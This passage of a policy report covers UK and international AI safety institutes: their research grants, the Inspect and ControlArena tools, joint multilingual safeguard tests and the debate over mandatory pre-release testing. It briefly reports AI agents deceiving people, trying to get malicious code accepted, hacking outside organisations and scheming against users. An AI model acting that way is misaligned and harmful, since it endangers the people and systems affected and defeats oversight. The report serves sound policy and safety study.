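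The two announcements appear unrelated, since AISI's report concerned a different model and OpenAI seems to have made its decision alone. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company for the decision but objects that a private business should not decide whether to release such a product.

Other releases changed in 2026, but those changes can't be traced to a published government test. Testing may have delayed the wider launch of GPT-5.6, since officials wanted to test the model first, but the government has not published any result that would explain the delay. No institute has published a finding that prompted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

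Smaller cases may have gone unreported. Companies often don't announce launch dates in advance, so a company that delayed a release by a week to fix something AISI had found wouldn't need to tell anyone.

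## How do governments pay for safety research outside their own institutes?

A government test can show that a model deceives people, but not how to train one that doesn't. Finding out how takes further research, which AI companies have only part of the incentive to do. A developer that finds a better way to keep AI agents under control pays for all the research, but once it publishes the method, its rivals can use it for free. If it keeps the method secret, its rivals' models stay as dangerous as before. Economists call such knowledge a public good and expect companies to produce too little of it.

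Companies pay for some safety research because customers don't want a product that ignores instructions. They have less reason to fund work that may take ten years to produce useful results, or that may show that their own approach is wrong. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, conceded a similar point in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), calling for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". An institute can't hire all those teams. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) describes grants as a way to draw on researchers in universities, industry laboratories and civil society.

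### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest grant programme, which pays for alignment research, started in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft also back it, as do the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and several philanthropic funders. The announcements don't state how much of the money comes from the British government.

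AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty applications won funding, or about one in 13. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million.

The winners include people who don't usually work on AI. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect behaviour. One of their questions is what changes when a designer can decide what an AI system remembers and forgets, which no employer can do with human staff. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. The results of their method should follow a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict what sort of model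 training will produce.

A third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with both communicating in ordinary language. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. He may have had no say in the award, because reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the proposals, but AISI's announcement doesn't explain how it handled the connection.

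Officials promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August AISI was telling applicants on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely that year. This may be because, according to the site, the whole £27 million was awarded in the first round. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants.

### Smaller grants, from hospitals to hacking

In May 2024 UK ministers offered up to £8.5 million for research on how society can withstand AI's risks, according to the government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. The first phase was worth £4 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. According to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* (2025), more than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI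 chose the final 20. Each received up to £200,000.

AISI funds research at other institutions through grants. The science centre of Britain's workplace safety regulator is studying AI in high-hazard environments. A researcher at Nottingham is working out how to investigate accidents that involve AI, and a team at Imperial College London is designing a more secure way to run models on confidential data. Other projects deal with workers' skills, wearable devices and judges' use of AI. AISI announced these grants two months after its change of name, so it was still funding research on some of the social questions that the word "security" seemed to leave out.

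The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, is closer to AISI's own work. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* put the fund at £5 million. Universities and non-profits anywhere can apply for £50,000 to £200,000 to study problems such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI. In *Grants*, AISI asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition is sensible but hard to check, since every applicant has a reason to claim they meet it.

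### ARIA's change of course

The research agency ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme running from mid-2024 to late 2027. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, designed it around a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system run part of a power grid, for example, only if the system came with a mathematical guarantee that the risk of harm stayed below an agreed limit. ARIA planned to give one non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning this needed. Nine other teams, two of them led from Oxford, looked for practical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

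ARIA cancelled the £18 million grant before awarding it. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all beaten his expectations, and that many of the abilities he had meant to pay for would soon arrive "by default". In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), his successor, Nora Ammann, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA moved the money into tools for proving that software is correct, and later chose cybersecurity as their first use.

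A formal proof covers every input that a program's specification allows, while ordinary testing checks only a sample. An attacker therefore can't find an untested input that makes the program misbehave. The American defence research agency DARPA showed years ago that software built this way could withstand expert attackers, even on a manned helicopter. The obstacle was the amount of work, since verifying seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years.

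AI can do most of the search for a proof, and a small, trusted program can then check every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, cites a 2025 benchmark in which language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language but only 27% in another. ARIA offered £20 million in that call, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. The teams work in eight-week cycles: six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, one week in which an independent red team attacks it, and one week choosing a harder target. ARIA has since funded eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

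A proof can't help if the specification leaves something out. ARIA also excludes attacks that work by deceiving people or compromising suppliers, and estimates that the remaining attacks cause 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. In the worst case in AISI's July 2026 incident, the agent tried to persuade a human maintainer to accept malicious code, which is the kind of attack ARIA excludes.

### How the sums compare

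Canada runs its programme through CIFAR, a research organisation that helps fund the Alignment Project. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that four Canadian researchers had won funding this way. Two of them, both at Amii, received $165,000 each.

The American and European programmes are harder to match with the British ones. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, which is closer to buying evaluations than to funding research.

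| Programme | Sum | Dates | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Over £27m | First grants in February 2026 | Includes money from companies, charities and other governments |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £8.5m | Announced in May 2024 | The 20 awards come to £4m at most |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | Opened in March 2025 | A budget, not a total of awards |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | Now mostly about proving software correct |
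| Canadian grants | $165,000 each for two researchers | 2026 | Part of the Alignment Project, so perhaps counted in its total |
| US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m | 2023–24 | Covers AI safety in general, not just frontier models |
| European Commission tender | About €9m | 2025 onwards | A contract for services |

The four British figures add up to almost £100 million, but that total overstates what the government has spent on making frontier models safe. ARIA helps fund the Alignment Project, so some money may be counted twice, and most of the largest sum no longer pays for work on AI models themselves.

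The amounts are still large for this field. Open Philanthropy, the biggest charitable funder, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025). The Alignment Project's initial £15 million (about $20 million) was larger, though its grants could run longer than a year. Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder.

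### Computing time and free software

University teams need computing power and model access as well as money to experiment on large models. The Alignment Project therefore offers cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, and AISI considers requests for computing from Challenge Fund applicants case by case. ARIA expects each of its cybersecurity teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing per eight-week cycle, or up to about £1 million over ten months, which is a large part of the grant. British researchers can also use Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol.

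Software is cheaper to share, because an extra user costs AISI almost nothing. AISI released its evaluation toolkit, Inspect, in April 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them, and Inspect runs the model, gives it tools such as a command line, and records what it does. A second model can grade answers that have no single correct wording. Institutes in other countries use Inspect, as do the private testers METR and Apollo Research. When two organisations run the same test on the same software, they can compare results without having to check whether the code caused a difference. However, an error in Inspect could affect every organisation that uses it at once.

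AISI has kept adding to it. In November 2024 AISI released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. It added a sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, and then ControlArena, a library for experiments on containing agents that might be working against their users. In June 2026 AISI released parts of the engineering behind its own evaluations, and that autumn it added Transect, which helps testers follow what an agent did during a long run.

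### What has the money produced?

Inspect has the clearest result, since people outside government chose to use it. The grants are harder to judge because most alignment grantees have had less than a year to work. The systemic safety projects were due to run for about 12 months from April 2025, but AISI still described them as under way in May 2026. Nobody appears to have published an independent review of any of the British programmes.

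ARIA's early progress includes work by HASH, a start-up that interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and is now working with industrial partners. This is useful preparation, but it has not yet made supply chains safer. The cybersecurity projects, due to finish by the end of November 2027, should give firmer evidence because a red team will try to break each piece of software.

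A better early sign is that ARIA dropped an £18 million plan when its assumptions proved wrong. Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants, so going ahead would mainly have meant spending the money to keep to schedule. The decision hurt the teams that ARIA had already paid to spend three and a half months preparing bids.

### Should AI companies pay instead?

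Taxpayers might reasonably object to funding research that some of the world's richest companies need for their own products. The Stanford alignment project, for example, will test whether a technical change can make training converge faster, which any developer would welcome. Dalrymple said AI companies could use ARIA's free toolkit to train their next models to reason better, and called this a "win-win". Better reasoning would help the companies commercially whether or not it made their models safer.

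ARIA's cancelled grant also supports the objection. If companies were about to develop those abilities anyway, the grant would have added very little. The same reasoning favours grants for work that companies tend to neglect, such as investigating accidents in hospitals or testing whether a popular safety method fails.

Companies pay for some outside research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, runs a fund that gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees in one round, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grantee, Apollo Research, received money to build monitors that detect scheming agents. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its own training service. But a company that chooses the projects can avoid ones that are awkward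 for it, and credits for its own product also bring it users.

The Alignment Project is a compromise in which companies contribute money and AISI, a public body, runs the competition. This is better value for taxpayers than paying for everything, but it makes AISI depend on a company whose models it tests. OpenAI supplies about a fifth of the AISI-led fund, and AISI would struggle to replace that money if OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have received gentler treatment in return, since AISI published its unflattering findings on GPT-6 Astra seven months after the donation. A compulsory levy on developers would remove the dependence, because no company could withhold its share after a bad report, but Parliament would have to legislate for it and most of the companies are American.

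## What have other countries built, and do the institutes work together?

Canada and Australia, which help fund the Alignment Project, have their own AI safety institutes. So do Japan, Singapore, South Korea, France, India and Germany, and China has a looser equivalent. None has a public record of early access to models comparable to AISI's, and none had access to Mythos when AISI tested it in April 2026.

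Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of ten other countries is probably too high. They link it to a British announcement of May 2024, when governments meeting in Seoul agreed to form a network of institutes. Some of those governments did not yet have an institute. Germany, for example, didn't decide to create one until June 2026.

| Country | Start | Host | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | A government IT agency, with 12 ministries taking part | Guides, standards and evaluation tools |
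| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Testing methods, including tests in several languages |
| Canada | November 2024 | The federal industry department | Research funding and evaluation |
| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state research institute | Policy research and model evaluation |
| France | January 2025 | Existing agencies, under the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Evaluation and security |
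| India | January 2025 | The IT ministry's IndiaAI Mission | Research through a network of universities |
| China | February 2025 | An association of existing universities and laboratories | Research and international exchanges |
| Australia | Announced in November 2025 | The industry department | Advice to government, and testing |
| Germany | June 2026 | The cybersecurity agency and the network regulator, for now | Advice to government on frontier models |

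Most of these bodies are small. According to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), Japan's institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. The report puts the American centre at about 60 and AISI at about 200. Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of AISI's annual funding. Australia's institute was still "being established" in May 2026, when the Australian Government (2026) signed an agreement on its behalf.

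Several governments also built their institutes out of agencies they already had. Japan's institute calls itself a "virtual organization". According to J-AISI (2026), the Cabinet Office and other ministries direct it, five research and technology bodies work with it, and its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also the chief data officer of an insurance group. The institute admits that this structure makes it hard to respond quickly and that civil service conditions make it hard to recruit. A government can announce such a body at little cost because the staff already work for the state. But reusing existing staff is a poor way to acquire expertise that the state lacks, and Britain hired from outside mainly to get that expertise.

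### Standards, security and a seat at the table

Britain set up its institute mainly because ministers had become worried about catastrophic risk. Few of the others started that way.

Japan founded its institute after leading the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's talks on rules for advanced AI. The institute's task is to help the public and private sectors use AI safely, and its definition of safety includes fairness and privacy, which AISI has largely left to others. It has published guides to red-teaming, data quality and the job of a chief AI officer. More than 30 organisations have joined its working groups on subjects such as robotics and healthcare. Its staff also help run the international committee that writes AI standards. This work is useful to Japanese companies that want to install models built by others, but it has little to do with finding out what unreleased models can do.

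Japanese ministers have since become more interested in frontier models. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026), published in July, warns of AI agents that find unknown software flaws and attack on their own. Ministers want the institute to evaluate highly capable models to deter threats to national security, and had already planned to double its staff (Asia News Network, *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*). The Basic Plan still aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", so ministers have added security to their original motive.

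Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI safety and security institute, apparently with cyberattacks mainly in mind, according to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. Outside proposals would extend its work to chemical, biological and nuclear risks and loss of control, and would give it €60 million to €75 million a year, about as much as AISI. The state of Saarland wanted the institute for the sake of its own economy and offered to cover the rent for a time, but the government chose Berlin for the first phase.

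Other governments mostly wanted a voice in international discussions. China's association introduced itself during the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes, which gave foreign researchers somebody to talk to. India announced its institute in the weeks before that summit and promised research suited to Indian languages and conditions. J-AISI reports that attending India's 2026 summit "enhanced Japan's presence" among safety specialists. Attendance matters because the people at these meetings write the testing methods that others later adopt.

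### From Seoul to NAAIMES

The international network began with the Seoul Statement of Intent in May 2024. The signatories described institutes that would work on research, testing or guidance for "commercially and publicly available AI systems", as quoted by Pralle and colleagues. This wording doesn't mention unreleased models, so the network has never had a mandate to obtain them.

The US government convened the first meeting in San Francisco that November. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union (through its AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China and India are not members. Germany signed the Seoul statement and intends its new institute to join, but it is not yet a member.

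In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped the word "safety" from their name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name suits the American administration, which had already removed "safety" from the name of its own centre. It also fairly describes the network's work, which is mostly about method. The United States remains a member, and in February 2026 NIST wrote that its centre would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

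The network finished its first guidance document when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), covers automated tests of language models, and the members wrote it chiefly for private testers. It explains how to choose a benchmark, how to draw out a model's full ability, and which settings and records testers need so that others can compare their results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes papers that members published of their own. The French institute advised testers with little time or computing power to ask first which decision a result could change, then to run light tests and test further only where those find something. That is sensible advice for most of the members, which have far fewer staff than AISI.

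### What the joint tests found

The network has run three joint tests. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same exercises on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with published weights. They tested its academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up when summarising a text, and its abilities in several languages. The aim was to find out how institutes in different countries could produce comparable results.

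The second, which Singapore led in early 2025, produced the most useful findings. Nine members tested two open models in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. A language model graded the answers and human speakers checked them. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader varied with the language and the type of harm. A government therefore can't assume that a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will also refuse it in its citizens' language, or that an automated grader will detect the failure.

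The third exercise, published in July 2025, moved on to AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led those on hacking. The participants tested both open and closed models on public benchmarks. They focused more on problems with the tests than on the models' scores, because the methods for testing agents were still new.

All of these exercises used public benchmarks and models already on the market, so none was a safety check before release. This was practical, since ten governments could hardly have agreed with a developer on access to an unreleased model. But it means the network's joint tests have added little to what governments know about catastrophic risk. Their main value is that results from different institutes, such as those in Tokyo and London, are now somewhat easier to compare.

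### The agreements of 2026

Governments have handled their more sensitive cooperation through bilateral agreements, most of which include Britain. After AISI tested Mythos in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, and that many countries wanted to learn from AISI (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)).

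| Date (2026) | Countries | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | Britain and Australia | To share information and research, with staff exchanges possible |
| 30 June | Britain and Germany | To share evaluation practice and align research priorities |
| July | France and Germany | To make their institutes cooperate with each other and with ministries |
| 13 October | Britain and Canada | To share sensitive reports, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |
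| 12 November | Britain and Norway | To share practice on testing and knowledge of models' risks |

The announcements of these agreements don't mention sharing unreleased models. Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States did include sharing access to models, according to AISI's summary, but both countries had their own arrangements with the developers, while Australia and Norway have much less to offer in exchange.

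The Canadian agreement goes furthest. In the *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (UK Government, 2026), the two governments promise to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already have secure ways to exchange secrets. The Norwegian agreement is the weakest, since the ministers only committed to "explore" cooperation and stated that it creates no legal rights or obligations (UK Government, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

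Japan and South Korea have started more modestly. Their institutes held a first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants, on 8 and 9 October, according to the Japanese news report *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026).

### Can a country without frontier developers get early access?

Japan has come closest, though its access didn't depend on its safety institute's testing record. On 12 May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told his Japanese counterpart, Satsuki Katayama, that Japan's government and companies would get Mythos within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). The government and some financial institutions had it by early June, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). The public still could not use the model, so this was early access of a kind,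 but its purpose was to find and repair flaws in Japanese systems, and the offer came from a foreign finance minister. A week later the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newer models.

Japan's institute (J-AISI) has had a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic since October 2025. J-AISI describes it only as supporting "a trusted AI ecosystem", which doesn't explain what the cooperation involves. In November 2026 Japan was seeking early data on software vulnerabilities from American developers, a narrower request, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. This data may be easier to get than a model, because a developer that hands over a list of flaws doesn't risk losing its product. The recipient can also start repairs without a team of AI specialists.

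Developers have good reasons to refuse most requests for the model itself. Every extra institute adds to the risk of a leak and to the engineers' work before a launch. Pralle and colleagues point out that the German institute is currently part of two agencies with enforcement powers, so a developer might also fear that what it tells the testers will end up in a regulatory case. They recommend that the institute give those agencies only general findings that don't identify a developer.

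After the White House intervened in September 2026, however, the US government's permission may matter more to an American developer than how a German agency is designed.

### Can they rely on what others share?

For most countries, the realistic alternative is to let AISI or the American centre do the early testing and then ask for the results. This is efficient, and Germany has little choice for now. Until its institute is fully built, its ability to anticipate risks will depend heavily on what foreign partners are "willing to share", as Pralle and colleagues put it.

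Governments are least likely to publish the details their partners most need. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible about how testers work, but it would still withhold material on weapons, hacking and ways around safeguards. That is the right policy for publication, but it leaves a health ministry or a power company knowing that a model is dangerous without knowing what to defend against. The Five Eyes channels could solve this for Canada and perhaps Australia, but Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Germany are outside the alliance.

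Second-hand access can also fail when the institute providing it loses its own access. During the 17-day interruption of AISI's access in autumn 2026, a country relying on its early results would have received no new ones. The reversal that The Straits Times reported gave AISI's partners no claim to the results.

On 9 November 2026, nine national leaders, including those of Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, create a shared public repository and share timely information about serious incidents. The United States, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. The developers' promise to support independent evaluation applies only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements",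 so it doesn't oblige them to give a new institute access.

A country can check some of its partners' work once a model goes on sale. Its testers can repeat a published evaluation in Inspect, add prompts in their own language, and see whether the answers match. They can do more with open models. But they can't repeat a test like the one on Zero Energy, because customers don't get a version without cyber safeguards.

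## Should early access be voluntary or required by law?

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called on developers to let independent researchers test advanced models before release, and compared this with the safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring such tests. He argued that Britain might lose access to technology developed abroad if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

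People who want "mandatory testing" don't all want the same thing. A law could require developers to hand over a model for testing, require them to fix the problems testers find, or forbid a release until an official approves it. A country could require access without requiring approval, and some of the best arguments against licensing don't apply to requiring access alone.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

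Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, defended the voluntary system to MPs in July 2026, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said Britain had early access because it had built an institute with real expertise. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained such access through a statute, while Britain had recently tested all the core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI without one. He thought anyone proposing a different mechanism should have to show that it would work as well.

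The MP Charlie Maynard replied that AISI could not verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5 worked, and that it had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan denied that AISI had failed to evaluate the models. Both could be right, since testers can evaluate a model and still run out of time. But Narayan's claim about coverage looked weaker less than two months later, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

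Voluntary arrangements are also quick to change. As eWeek pointed out, a legal duty would have to specify whether it covered only the base model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. In 2023, Parliament would probably have written that definition with chatbots in mind, but the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents.

Companies may be more candid with a tester who can't punish them. OpenAI quickly repaired the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, whereas a company that expected a fine might have asked its lawyers to dispute the finding. Developers also give AISI help that would be hard to write into a statute, such as live signals from their safety filters, or an engineer who answers questions in the week of a launch. However, a law could set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more, which they would still have reason to do because they want the expert criticism.

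Reynolds objects that a developer that dislikes British rules can launch elsewhere first, leaving British businesses to wait longer for tools they may need to defend themselves against hackers. This is a serious objection to a law that holds models back for months, but a much weaker one to a law that requires a few weeks' access while the developer is still preparing its launch. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so legal duties don't automatically drive developers away. But Britain is a smaller market, and they could more easily do without it.

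### The case for a legal duty

Under a voluntary system, the companies that cooperate take most of the criticism. AISI's least flattering reports are about Anthropic and OpenAI, which let it test their models. A company that expects a bad result can avoid one by refusing access, whereas a legal duty to provide access would apply to every company.

In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's testing had not stopped xAI's model Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images (Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026)). AISI has announced no partnership with xAI and has published nothing to indicate that it examined Grok before release, so the case is a better example of what can happen when a company doesn't take part than of a failed test.

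If the law required developers to give AISI early access to their models, they would also lose their easiest way to retaliate against a critical report, which is to withhold the next model. AISI's staff would then have less reason to soften their reports. But a duty on developers wouldn't protect AISI from ministers, who can still move, redirect or close it without legislation. A law meant to protect AISI would also need to cover its right to publish.

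When access is voluntary, officials have to stay on good terms with the companies, and the two sides can become very close. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She also objected that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA. A law requiring early access wouldn't stop people moving between government and industry, but access would depend less on personal connections.

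The worst interruptions of 2026 seem to have come from Washington, which weakens this case. No British statute could have overridden June's export controls on Anthropic's models. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a duty on companies selling models in Britain would not have covered it. A British law might have helped during the 17-day loss of access in September, because the White House had only made a request and the companies could have replied that they were legally bound to share. But they might equally have delayed their British launches to avoid offending either government.

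A paper publicised by the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would address the problem more directly, though Britain would need something to offer in return.

### What European law requires

The European Union has chosen legal duties. Its AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a group that includes the frontier models. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can add others, based on criteria such as their tested abilities, number of users and access to tools. The system then works in five steps:

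1. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate its own model, including by attacking its safeguards. It must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.
2. Under Article 91, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can demand documents and information.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts.
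4. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A 3% fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1%, for refusing access, but Article 101 applies the 3% maximum to that too.

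The AI Office could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could matter a lot, since Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The code doesn't require the evaluator to be a government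 body, so a developer can comply without showing its model to any public institute.

### Why this is not a right to test before release

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office the power to evaluate a model, but it doesn't mention release, and it doesn't require a developer to offer a model before launch or to wait for the results. The summary introducing *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) goes further than the article's text by claiming that the Commission can evaluate models "before release".

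Lawyers could argue about whether the AI Office may step in so early. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they are put on the market. But the Commission's guidelines say a model's life begins with its main training run, so some of the developer's duties start before launch. Even if the AI Office won that argument, it would first have to consult a board of member states and send a request with its reasons and a deadline. Those steps could easily use up a testing window as short as some of AISI's.

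The AI Office has started with formal requests for information. It sent the first on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A less reliable account, Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and puts the number of companies at more than 30.

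That summer's incidents, in which AI agents hacked outside organisations, gave the Commission a reason to go further. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents.

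The EU also got no early warning through these powers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The Commission is not known to have evaluated a model under Article 92 or fined a developer. Staffing may be one reason, since the unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). AISI has about three times as many technical staff but no power to demand anything. With no evaluation known, Narayan's statement that no country outside the United States had obtained early access through a statute still seems true, even though the European powers took effect the month after he made it.

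### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. When an MP asked in mid-2025 whether the government would make testing before release compulsory, the minister Feryal Clark said it would "bring forward AI legislation" and keep the manifesto commitment (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Ten days later, asked about statutory powers for AISI, she said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. By the time Narayan replaced Clark that autumn, Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* was calling the bill "repeatedly delayed". In July 2026, when asked about AI legislation in the House of Lords, a minister pointed to a different bill, meant to make regulation more favourable to growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*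 (2026).

The July incidents put pressure on this position. On 3 August Narayan told Reuters that Britain would consider regulating advanced models if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. He said he was focused on outcomes rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism", Sandle reported. He did not explain how anyone would know that voluntary testing had failed. Ministers announced no bill even after the White House interrupted AISI's access the following month.

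In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that access alone would not be enough, because AISI can advise a developer to reduce a risk but can't require it to.

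The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further on 18 November. Their *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to demand a model or halt its deployment. The committee also wants controls on how companies use models internally, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The July incidents happened during developers' own tests, so these measures would probably have done more about them than a right to test finished models.

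The government seems undecided. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described it as struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. By December the government preferred to seek an international agreement through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, though Business Quarter reports that Andy Burnham has kept open the option of acting before those talks end.

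### American states ask for reports

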